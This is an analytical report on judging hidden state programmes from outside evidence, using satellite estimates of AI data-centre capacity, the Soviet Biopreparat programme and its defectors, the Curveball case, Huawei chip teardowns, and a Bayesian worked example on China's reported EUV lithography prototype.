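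### The laser laboratory at Mianyang

Reuters reported in January 2025 that analysts, including Eveleth, had identified a very large laser-fusion laboratory under construction at Mianyang, a centre of Chinese nuclear weapons research. Satellite images showed a distinctive layout of four long arms around a central hall. A laser-fusion machine needs this layout because its beams gain energy in long bays before meeting in a chamber, where they compress a pellet of hydrogen. The analysts judged the hall to be about one and a half times the size of its counterpart at the National Ignition Facility in California.

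The shape and size of the buildings were visible, but the presence of lasers had to be inferred. Construction documents made that inference much stronger because they described a laser-fusion laboratory on the same plot. The laboratory's main purpose was harder to determine, since laser-fusion machines can serve both weapons research and energy research. A bigger hall doesn't prove that the lasers will be more powerful, or that they will work.

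### Estimating chips from cooling fans

A data centre's outside equipment can give a rough figure for the computing inside. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling system limits how many of them can run. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers identify the type of cooling unit in a satellite image, count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter. They estimate each unit's capacity by comparing it with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then calculate:

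IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

One check of the model used a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, which has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts.

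Epoch AI warns that the true cooling capacity could be twice its estimate or half of it, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. If 100,000 H100 chips need 130 megawatts, a site with an estimated 260 megawatts would hold about 200,000 chips, but the true number could be anywhere from 100,000 to 400,000. Epoch AI thinks its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, which would narrow the range to between 143,000 and 280,000. The factor of 1.4 may be optimistic for new sites, because the researchers adjusted the model to fit some of the data they tested it on.

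Misidentifying the type of cooling equipment can cause a larger error than miscounting fans. The model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which is unrealistic for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious outside fans, yet they can hold tens of thousands of chips.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. A year earlier the figure was 15 per cent, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The database now has 96 sites, most of them in the United States. Epoch AI learned of many of these data centres from company announcements and the news, so the 46 per cent does not measure the chance of finding a secret site, which a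 later section considers. Outsiders know much less about China. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that published estimates of the country's total data-centre capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, examines one of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The study excludes the northern zone because it had far fewer cooling towers than the others, too few for buildings full of AI chips. An estimate based only on floor space would have included it.

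The cooling equipment on the other four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. Three appeared to be running. One image showed water vapour above a cooling tower, and others showed coloured ghost images of the fans, a sign that the blades were moving. Cars were parked outside one building. A local government notice from around 23 September confirmed that construction of the fourth was complete, and Epoch AI expects it to start operating in late December.

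These clues date events only loosely. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) records a crane over one building on 5 March 2026 and moving fans there on 12 May. Epoch AI lists the building as operational from 12 May, but it could have started operating up to 68 days earlier.

Epoch AI adjusted for reports that only about 76 per cent of the racks in the area were in use, which left 170 megawatts for the three running buildings. From estimates of Huawei's sales, it inferred that the buildings probably held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have the computing capacity of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. At 130 megawatts per 100,000 chips, the same power would run about 131,000 H100s. An analyst who assumed the site used Nvidia chips would therefore have overestimated its computing capacity by about 60 per cent, even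 with the right power figure.

The estimate is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest by computing capacity. Even the top of the range would be only about 13 per cent. The comparison is therefore more reliable than the chip count, though it covers only one site, not China's total capacity. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

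### Size without purpose

Cottier and Bye believe that Horinger serves many kinds of customer, but they can't identify those customers from the images. Epoch AI has the same difficulty in the United States, where AI companies often rent data centres under secret agreements. If a state programme rented two floors of a commercial building, the fans on the roof would look no different. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images also reveal little about the number and type of chips inside. Epoch AI's method has weakened their point about quantity, but Epoch AI still needs other evidence to identify the type of chip.

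People make bolder guesses about military sites. In January 2025 the *Financial Times* published satellite images of a huge construction site south-west of Beijing, with deep excavations and many cranes. American officials and military experts described it as a future wartime command centre, several times the size of the Pentagon, with bunkers that could protect China's leaders in a nuclear war. The excavations could be for bunkers, but they could also be for ordinary basements, car parks or tunnels. The officials and experts may still be right, and the officials may have had secret evidence.

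A command centre should eventually have communications equipment, guarded entrances and several separate power supplies. A secret AI laboratory should have a large substation and a great deal of cooling. It was too early to look for any of this while the site was mostly holes. Comparisons with the Pentagon made the site's purpose seem more certain, but the area of a building site is weak evidence of what will be built on it.

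### Underground sites and missing images

An underground site is easiest to see during construction. At Yumen, workers dug open pits for what may be launch control centres, dug trenches connecting each pit to ten silos, and then covered them all over. Someone who looked only at the finished field could miss them, but older images still show them. A tunnel into a mountain hides more, though its builders still have to put the excavated rock somewhere. Broken rock takes up roughly one and a half times as much room as solid rock, so a heap of 150,000 cubic metres suggests about 100,000 cubic metres of tunnel. The heap doesn't show how the builders will use the space. According to Sensors and Systems, analysts used commercial images in 2021 to identify a possible new tunnel at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site.

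Once a tunnel is in use, its ventilation, power lines and waste heat may still reveal it. These traces are weak if the work needs little power. Allison and Herzog point out that enriching uranium requires large plants or produces detectable emissions, but that a state can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory.

Outsiders also depend on companies that need government licences to sell images. The Kyl–Bingaman amendment, a US law of 1996, bars American companies from selling images of Israel sharper than those available from other commercial sources. Governments can press companies to delay or withhold images during a war. A missing image is therefore poor evidence about a site until the analyst knows whether the cause was cloud, a lack of customers or a restriction. Free European images and foreign suppliers can fill some gaps.

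### AI for searching and for hiding

AI reduces the work of searching. Software can compare thousands of images and flag changes for a person to examine, and Epoch AI uses AI tools to find permits in local databases. But even a good program produces many false leads over a large area. If it divided China into one-square-kilometre blocks and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, analysts would have about 9,600 false leads to check. States also disguise their sites. Allison and Herzog cite early promise in combining thermal images with AI, but say that disguise still makes it hard for software to find nuclear sites unaided.

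The same technology can help a state to hide. Allison and Herzog argue that AI could replace some of the specialists a weapons programme needs, and that 3D printing and computer simulation could reduce its need for conspicuous factories and tests. They represent the contest as a simple difference:

relative advantage = ability to hide − ability to detect

The model starts hiding at 20 and detection at 50. Subtracting detection from hiding gives −30, an advantage for the detectors. Nobody has measured either number, and the model is meant as a way to organise thinking rather than a forecast. It assumes that hiding improves smoothly, driven by commercial AI, while detection improves in occasional jumps after a crisis. Commercial satellites fit that assumption badly, because they have also improved quickly for business reasons.

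AI can also produce convincing fake images, and Korda lists manipulated satellite imagery among the field's growing problems. A forger could add a factory to a picture or remove one. An analyst who receives a striking image from a stranger should check another company's archive for images of the same site on nearby dates, because forging a single screenshot is much easier than altering the archives of several competing companies.

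## Evidence from leaks, defectors and finished products

In overhead images, a laboratory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks much like one that grows them for weapons. Even an inspector inside may struggle to tell them apart, because Smithson's *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* notes that the same kinds of fermenter make medicines, beer and dairy products. Someone who works there may know what the laboratory is for. People can also report plans and failures, which don't show up in thermal images or building permits. But they can report only what their managers let them learn, and managers in the Soviet biological weapons programme often lied to their staff.

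### Biopreparat and its legends

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write the final text, but according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, its leaders had approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971. In 1973 they created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation for medicines and biotechnology, to hide much of the work. Biopreparat did some civilian work, but Christopher Davis, a former British defence intelligence analyst, puts it at no more than about 15 per cent of the activity at any site (Davis (1999), in *Nuclear Blindness*).

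Estimates of its size still differ. Smithson counts about 65,000 people in the whole programme, roughly 30,000 of them in Biopreparat. Davis estimates that Biopreparat alone had at least 50,000 people at 52 sites, while Urban (1993), in *The Cold War's Deadliest Secret*, puts the number at 25,000. The estimates probably differ partly because they count different people, since the 52 sites included garages and workshops.

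Managers told staff different stories, known as legends, depending on their clearance. CISSM (2013), a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, describes an "open legend" that an institute did civilian work and a "closed legend" that it developed defences against germ warfare. Only people with a special clearance learned that the work was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

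An outsider who interviewed ten randomly chosen Vector employees would have had a 93 per cent chance of meeting none who had the clearance. All ten could then have honestly described Vector as a civilian or defensive institute. Some would have had doubts, because newcomers noticed the heavy security and thought it odd that they could not talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, thought only a child could have failed to guess what the work was for. But ten employees' suspicions are weaker evidence than one document, or testimony from one person who had been told what the work was for.

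### What Western services believed before 1989

In 1959 an American U-2 photographed Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, where the Soviet Union tested biological weapons in the open air. In a 1965 study that drew on the flight, CIA analysts noted that people seemed to live downwind of the site, and that there was much less information about biological weapons than about nuclear or chemical ones. They suggested that the Soviet Union might have no offensive programme, according to Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?*. They also admitted that they knew almost nothing about the island, so they should have given little weight to the lack of information.

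Suspicion grew after April 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet informants. The most useful came from a doctor who had spoken to colleagues treating the victims. The victims' symptoms did not fit the official explanation, so the doctor could show that it was wrong without access to the laboratory.

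By 1985 American analysts had a fairly good outline of the Soviet programme. The CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) reported that the programme had begun to use genetic engineering and that secret institutes across the country did the research. The analysts expected ordinary microbiology plants to switch to making weapons when ordered, and Leitenberg later confirmed that the Soviet Union had at least seven or eight standby plants. But they could not firmly connect known weapons tests to the new research. They also treated "yellow rain", an alleged toxin attack in South-East Asia, as an established case. CISSM finds that the Soviet programme never produced the fungal toxins in question, but a reader in 1985 would have had trouble telling this false alarm from the good intelligence.

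Davis recalled in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that by the mid-to-late 1980s his colleagues were sure the programme existed, while academics remained sceptical. Hindsight may have affected his memory, but the 1985 memorandum supports his account.

### What Pasechnik knew

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Analysts had been arguing about whether Soviet biological weapons were meant only for the battlefield. Pasechnik's information convinced Davis that a large part of the programme was strategic, with plague and smallpox intended for use against whole populations. He also described a network of institutes that the British had known only in outline.

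Pasechnik's own view was limited too. He was a first-rate witness on his own laboratory but a poor one on war plans. He told Urban that nobody had ever directly explained why his institute existed. He had worked out the programme's aims from top-secret papers sent to him, and did not learn that it broke a treaty until after he defected. His institute was in the middle of a city, so it used harmless vaccine strains, and other sites handled the dangerous ones. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow the leadership's decisions about biological weapons, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016).

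The British and American ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry, sent Gorbachev a secret memo about the biological weapons programme. The memo eventually reached historians among a Soviet official's papers. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, finds its account very selective and concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president. A leaked document can be authentic and still mislead, because its author may have been trying to deceive its intended reader.

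In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and allowed no video. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts said the light in a steel test chamber was broken, and when a colleague handed Davis a torch, one of them seized it and would not let go. The chamber's inner door was badly dented. Davis thought explosive tests had caused the dents, but the hosts said workmen had used a hammer to make the door fit. The dents proved little by themselves, but they meant more to visitors who had heard about such tests from Pasechnik, and the visitors left more suspicious than they had arrived.

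President Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme in April 1992, just over 20 years after Soviet leaders approved its expansion. That autumn Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, defected to the United States. He had much wider access than Pasechnik, but some of his claims have not held up. He said the Soviet Union had planned to put plague and smallpox on its SS-18 intercontinental missiles, and Davis also wrote of missiles carrying plague. Leitenberg found no evidence of such warheads, and CISSM notes that Alibek had not mentioned the SS-18 in his debriefings, which illustrates why dramatic claims that a witness first makes years later deserve extra caution.

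The CIA and the Pentagon also thought Alibek exaggerated how much the programme could produce. But visitors to the Stepnogorsk plant in Kazakhstan found a very large production capacity, including ten four-storey fermenters. Their visits were better evidence of the equipment's size than of how much it had ever produced. The military's three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, so most of what is known concerns the civilian half of the programme, which the defectors came from and the visitors were allowed to see.

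### Curveball

An Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, he described seven production units, three of them already in use, and named six locations and several engineers. The American government included his story in its case for war without a caveat.

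Curveball's account was false. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* reported that investigators discovered after the war that he had been outside Iraq at times when he claimed to have been working on the weapons. Checking his movements could have exposed this earlier. A presidential commission found that the Pentagon's human intelligence service had not tried to validate his reports, and that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble with him.

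A different check did reassure officials. In December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director wrote that American contractors had confirmed or replicated Curveball's design and that "it works", according to a paper published by the Federation of American Scientists. Leitenberg investigated and concluded that the contractors had only made drawings, which Secretary of State Colin Powell showed to the United Nations in 2003 (Federation of American Scientists (2006)).

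Officials needed to know whether Curveball had seen the laboratory he described, but they tested whether such a laboratory was possible. Even a working replica would have been weak evidence that he had seen one, because a chemical engineer can invent a laboratory that would work. If an invented design was nearly as likely as a real one to pass the contractors' test, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

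### How to weigh a source

Assessing testimony starts with the witness's access. It helps to break the testimony into separate claims and ask whether the witness saw each thing, heard about it or worked it out. Pasechnik saw his own test rooms, but he had heard or worked out most of what he could say about Soviet strategy. A single verdict on his reliability would give too little weight to his account of the test rooms and too much to his claims about strategy.

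A source's motives help to show which claims need the most checking, though a bad motive doesn't make a claim false. Pasechnik said he defected out of disgust at the work, which may well be true, but any defector also needs another country's welcome, and alarming news can help to secure it. A source may also be working for the other side. After President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced Soviet policy.

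The best details to check are often dull ones, such as dates of employment, travel and the layout of a building, because a liar is likely to have prepared the exciting part of the story more carefully. A detail counts for most if the source could not have guessed it or found it in a newspaper. Precise details are weak evidence of honesty until someone has checked them. Curveball described seven units and six sites in an account that turned out to be false.

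Independence matters most when several sources seem to agree. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a programme exists, and three people report it, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If their reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 27 and the probability rises to 75 per cent. If two of them are repeating the third, the combined ratio is only 3 and the probability is 25 per cent. Mistaking one repeated claim for several confirmations is known as circular reporting. The only remedy is to trace each report back to whoever first made the claim.

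The claim about mobile laboratories may have had such a history. In 1998 Scott Ritter, a UN weapons inspector, told the Iraqi exile leader Ahmed Chalabi that he suspected Iraq of hiding mobile weapons laboratories, according to *Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006). If exiles then spread the idea, Ritter's suspicion could have come back to Western governments as an Iraqi's testimony, though nobody has proved this.

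False names make tracing harder, because two witnesses who use different names for the same engineer may seem to be describing two people. The investigator has to match the accounts by other details, such as the engineer's speciality, previous employer and date of arrival. Journalists and intelligence agencies also conceal their sources' identities, so readers often can't tell whether two unnamed insiders, such as those who told Reuters about the Shenzhen project, got their information independently.

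### The chip inside the Mate 60 Pro

A finished product avoids many of these problems, because anyone who can buy it can examine it. In late August 2023 Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. The company advertised satellite calls but gave no information about the power of the main chip, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the leading foreign chipmakers, and many observers thought Chinese factories were far behind.

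The Canadian firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. In a teardown, analysts remove the chip, measure it and compare its features with those of known manufacturing processes. They can also study a cross-section of its layers and materials under an electron microscope, as analysts did for Yole Group's *Huawei Mate 60 Pro*. TechInsights found a 107-square-millimetre processor made by SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, with its second-generation 7-nanometre process. It was the most advanced Chinese manufacturing TechInsights had documented.

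TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro* describes a process that works without EUV. The discovery showed that China had got further with older equipment than many people expected, but it was not evidence that China had a secret EUV machine to replace the ones it could not buy.

A teardown also can't show the yield, the share of a factory's chips that work, because the phones on sale contain only chips that passed. A standard 300-millimetre wafer, the silicon disc on which chips are printed, has room for about 600 chips of this size. A yield of 90 per cent would give 540 working chips, and a yield of 30 per cent only 180, each costing three times as much to make. Bloomberg's report on the teardown acknowledged that it could not show how effective the process was, according to *Huawei Mate 60 Pro confirmed to use Chinese made chips*. Yole Group offers an analysis of the chip's manufacturing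 cost, but any such figure depends on an assumed yield.

Production volume is easier to judge over time. In 2024 TechInsights took apart Huawei's next flagship phone, the Pura 70 Ultra, and found a new processor made with the same 7-nanometre process (Sohail, in *Huawei’s Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*). SMIC could evidently keep up production for a second phone, so the first had not been a one-off. The second teardown also showed that Huawei had not yet moved to a 5-nanometre chip in its flagship phones. But a company with state support may go on making chips at a loss, so the teardown still didn't reveal the yield or the cost, which someone inside the factory would know.

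## A worked case: China's secret lithography machine

SMIC printed the Mate 60 Pro's processor with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. To make a 7-nanometre chip that way, a factory has to expose the same layer several times. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) point out in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that this is inefficient, hard to scale up and likely to spoil more chips. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres instead of 193, so it can print much finer lines in a single exposure. Export controls keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, and a Chinese EUV machine would remove one of the tightest limits on the country's chip industry.

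### How an EUV machine works

An EUV machine makes its light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. Each hit heats the tin to about 200,000 degrees Celsius and turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles that gives off EUV light. Air and glass absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and be focused with mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light onto a mask that carries the circuit pattern. More mirrors then shrink the reflected image and project it onto a silicon wafer coated with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light.

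The light source is one of the hardest parts. Even the best mirrors absorb about 30 per cent of the EUV light, so less than 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. The machine therefore needs a very powerful source to print wafers at a profitable speed. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer now at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that China would have made meaningful progress once its source was powerful and reliable enough and did not cause too much contamination.

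The mirrors are just as difficult. ASML gets them from the German company Zeiss, and each takes months to make. The manufacturer then has to make all the parts work together. An ASML machine has more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), written with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gilli and colleagues add that the tolerances are often smaller than an atom.

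### The December 2025 report

Two people with knowledge of the Shenzhen project told Reuters that its engineers had finished a prototype in early 2025. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The government wanted it to produce them by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The sources described a crude machine that filled nearly a whole factory floor. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus, the engineers made theirs many times larger to get more power. Its main weakness was the optics, because the project had struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. One source said an institute in Changchun got the machine running by working out how to integrate EUV light into the optical system.

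The project took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand from ASML's suppliers, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the real buyer. It also used export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, according to one of the two people and another source. Canon said it was not aware of such reports, and Nikon declined to comment. A camera films each graduate who takes apart lithography parts, and those who put a part back together get a bonus.

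If this account is right, the prototype already existed when ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a machine that a chipmaker would want to buy. Because insiders talked, the public learned of the prototype less than a year after its completion, a short lag for a project secretive enough to issue false identity cards.

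### What was public beforehand

Before December 2025, an attentive outsider could have found several traces. Lin Nan's team in Shanghai had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In March 2025 the Changchun institute advertised on its website for lithography researchers with doctorates, offering "uncapped" salaries, research grants of up to 4 million yuan (about $560,000) and another 1 million yuan in personal subsidies. As recently as October, sellers on Alibaba's auction site were offering older ASML lithography equipment.

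The auctions are almost worthless as evidence, because Chinese factories run many older ASML machines and need spare parts, so such sales would happen without a secret project. The recruitment notice is slightly better evidence. An institute that offers unlimited pay badly needs people, and this one specialises in optics, the prototype's main weakness. But an open research programme might have made the same offer. Huawei's private approaches to ASML employees would have been a stronger clue, but outsiders could not see them.

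The patents show that Lin, a former head of light-source technology at ASML, was working on the right problem. But a state that wanted to hide its best light source would be unlikely to let the designers publish patents on it, so Lin's team may have little to do with the Shenzhen project.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

An outsider can combine these clues using likelihood ratios. The ratios and starting odds here are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The claim to test is that a secret Chinese state project had a complete prototype that generated EUV light by the end of 2025. China was almost certainly working on EUV in some form, because it had announced the goal. A working prototype is much less certain, so suppose the odds start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent.

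If the patents and the recruitment notice each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they raise the odds from 0.25 to 0.56, a probability of 36 per cent. That ratio would be right for the patents if a country with a secret prototype had a 60 per cent chance of producing patents like these, and a country without one had a 40 per cent chance. An outsider who had found both signals in November 2025 would have had reason to keep looking, but not to believe that the machine existed.

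Now give the December report a ratio of 10:

odds = 0.25 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 10 ≈ 5.6

probability = 5.6 ÷ (1 + 5.6) ≈ 85%

This assumes that the patents and the notice are independent, but they may not be. Both institutes belong to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and one public funding drive could have prompted both the patents and the notice. If they are really one signal, the odds are 0.25 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.75, and the probability is 79 per cent. Without either of them it would still be 71 per cent, so the result depends mostly on the report.

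The main question is therefore whether a ratio of 10 is justified. It would be if the two insiders were independent and each had a ratio of a little over 3. If one was repeating the other, the ratio is only about 3 and the probability falls to about 64 per cent, even with both weak signals counted. The ratio should also reflect only what the insiders added. The reporters cited the patents and the recruitment notice too, so an outsider who lets these raise the ratio counts them twice.

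Chinese lithography also has a history of false alarms. In December 2023 a shareholder in Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the older of China's two main lithography companies, announced online that the company had achieved a 28-nanometre machine. The post soon disappeared, and Low and colleagues think the machine exists mostly in statements and rumours. In March 2025 Chinese media claimed that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year. No primary source ever confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026). The insiders' account is more believable than those stories, partly because someone inventing a triumph would probably not have described an oversized machine with poor optics that had never made a chip.

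### Two different finishing lines

The 85 per cent is the estimated chance that the machine exists, not that it will succeed. Suppose that the prototype, if it exists, has a 30 per cent chance of producing a working chip by the end of 2028. The outsider should then put the chance that it exists and produces a chip by that date at 0.85 × 0.3, or about 26 per cent.

ASML is the obvious comparison for judging China's progress. It built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that the first commercially available chips came in 2019. If China took the same 18 years, counted from early 2025, it would reach that stage in 2043. But the Shenzhen machine may be further along than ASML's was in 2001, so Low and colleagues tried several ways of aligning the two timelines.

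| Starting point in China | Interval from the history of EUV | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2015, when an industrial plan made EUV a goal | 23 years, from a research consortium in 1997 to 5-nanometre production in 2020 | 2038 |
| 2021, when serious development began | The same 23 years | 2044 |
| 2025 prototype, if it matches ASML's demonstration machines of 2008 | 12 years, to 2020 | 2037 |
| 2025 prototype, if it matches ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 | 14 years, to 2020 | 2039 |

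Low and colleagues conclude that any forecast should start from the late 2030s, seven years or more after the insiders' date of 2030. The two dates are compatible because the insiders meant working chips from a single prototype, while Low and colleagues mean machines in large-scale commercial use, printing chips at 5 nanometres or better. ASML had machines that could be called pre-commercial from 2006 until 2019. If China also needs a decade or so between the two milestones, it could print its first EUV chip in 2030 and reach commercial production around 2040. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel's prediction that China would have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030 is consistent with this timeline.

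Vague wording makes such forecasts look further apart than they are. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus depends on the phrase "fully functional EUV lithography machine". A single prototype might meet that description many years before any factory could rely on such a machine.

ASML's pace is only a starting point for estimating China's. China knows which methods worked, so it can skip dead ends such as the liquid xenon that ASML tried before tin. It can also hire ASML's former staff and steal the company's secrets. China's main state chip fund has about $48 billion to invest in its current phase, with lithography as an explicit target. AI could write software, improve simulations and perhaps help run experiments, and ASML's history doesn't account for this. Low and colleagues regard the size of AI's effect as a large source of uncertainty.

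There are also reasons to expect China to be slower. ASML developed its machines with TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which were the world's best chipmakers, while SMIC is smaller and less experienced. Chinese chipmakers have also been reluctant to test domestic lithography machines when they could use ASML's. Chinese suppliers make less than 1 per cent of the photoresist used even for several older kinds of lithography, and have barely begun research on photoresist for EUV.

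Most of the advantages should bring forward the first chip more than commercial production. A project can build one prototype from salvaged parts, but the second-hand market could never supply parts for the hundred or more machines a year that Chinese chipmakers might want. The gap between the first chip and commercial production could therefore be longer for China than for ASML. A forecast based on ASML's dates also leaves out the chance that China never reaches commercial production, because ASML is the one company that succeeded. Nikon and Canon were experienced makers of lithography machines and still failed to turn EUV into a business.

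### The American allegation of June 2026

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML executives that Washington believed one of the company's EUV machines could be operating in China. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, or any part specially designed for one (Gore-Langton 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). American officials told Bloomberg that ASML had exported related equipment, including systems for transporting EUV machines (Tom's Hardware, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*). They would not show evidence, saying it was too sensitive.

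Some people in the industry ridiculed the idea. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, notes that the machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in huge cargo planes and needs long installation and calibration. ASML argued that it builds few of them and has to service them constantly, so nobody could move or run one without the company noticing. ASML has an obvious interest in denying the charge, but the physical argument doesn't depend on its honesty.

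The officials may have had good secret evidence, but the United States had raised similar suspicions before without proving them. Suppose an outsider starts with a 2 per cent chance that a complete ASML machine is in China, and thinks officials would be three times as likely to make the allegation if it were true as if it were false. The allegation then raises the chance to about 6 per cent.

The allegation and ASML's denial should hardly change the estimate for the Shenzhen prototype. American officials could have become worried because they had read about the prototype, in which case the allegation only repeats the December report. The denial does not count against the prototype, because it concerned ASML's own shipments, whereas the insiders described salvaged and second-hand parts.

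### How much can China learn by taking machines apart?

Even if Chinese engineers have a complete ASML machine, as alleged, Gilli and colleagues argue that they would gain less from it than Washington fears. Taking it apart could teach them how individual components work and reveal some of the designers' choices, but not how to make thousands of interdependent processes run together, which ASML learned through years of trial and error. They would also lack the suppliers who made the parts and the technicians who keep the machine running. Small errors in alignment, temperature or vibration can ruin the chips, so a nearly correct copy may be useless to a factory.

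General Groves made a similar argument about blueprints and the Soviet bomb, and was soon proved wrong. But a bomb only has to work once, and a government will pay almost anything for it. A chipmaker needs a lithography machine that prints wafers all day, for years, with few defects. So the case for firm limits is much stronger for commercial production than for the first working chip.

It is also stronger against stolen machines than against hired people. Engineers have some of the experience that can't be learned from a machine, and the project's insiders said that copying ASML's technology would have been nearly impossible without ASML veterans. Chinese chipmaking has benefited from such recruits before. Low and colleagues say SMIC became a global company because of Liang Mong Song, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung, and the engineers he brought with him. But ASML lets only selected employees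 see its EUV secrets, so even a large group of veterans may have gaps in their knowledge, and they would still lack Zeiss's factory.

### Aishengna and the older type of machine

In late July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun making immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027. These machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. Reuters then identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a report that The Straits Times carried as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026).

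Aishengna had been on the company register for almost three years. Its entry listed two state-owned shareholders and registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion, but it had no website and had disclosed nothing about its work. Corporate and recruitment records also showed that it shared a Shanghai address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up with links to Huawei. The source said that Aishengna had absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE. A company with that much capital and no public business deserves a closer look, but an outsider would have needed a reason to search for it.

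The machines are for SMIC and two other large Chinese chipmakers. ASML shipped 131 immersion systems in 2025 (Sterling, *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*), so five machines would be less than 4 per cent of that total and 20 would be about 15 per cent. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical parts still come from Japan and that late deliveries have limited production in 2026. The newspaper's source also said that the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

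In September the *Financial Times* reported that Yuliangsheng's flagship machine used Zeiss projection lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. It is unclear how the lenses reached China. The report, summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), also says Huawei is paying for much of the lithography effort and persuading factories to try the machines.

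These reports add very little to the case that the Shenzhen prototype exists. China could make DUV machines without having an EUV prototype, so a ratio of 1.1 is generous. The reports are more useful for judging progress. Deliveries to SMIC would give Chinese engineers practice running domestic machines in a real factory, which Low and colleagues consider one of the most valuable signs to watch. That is a reason to bring the DUV forecast forward a little. Low and colleagues had expected domestic machines to be making 7-nanometre chips at scale by the mid-2030s, and five machines awaiting tests are still a long way from that.

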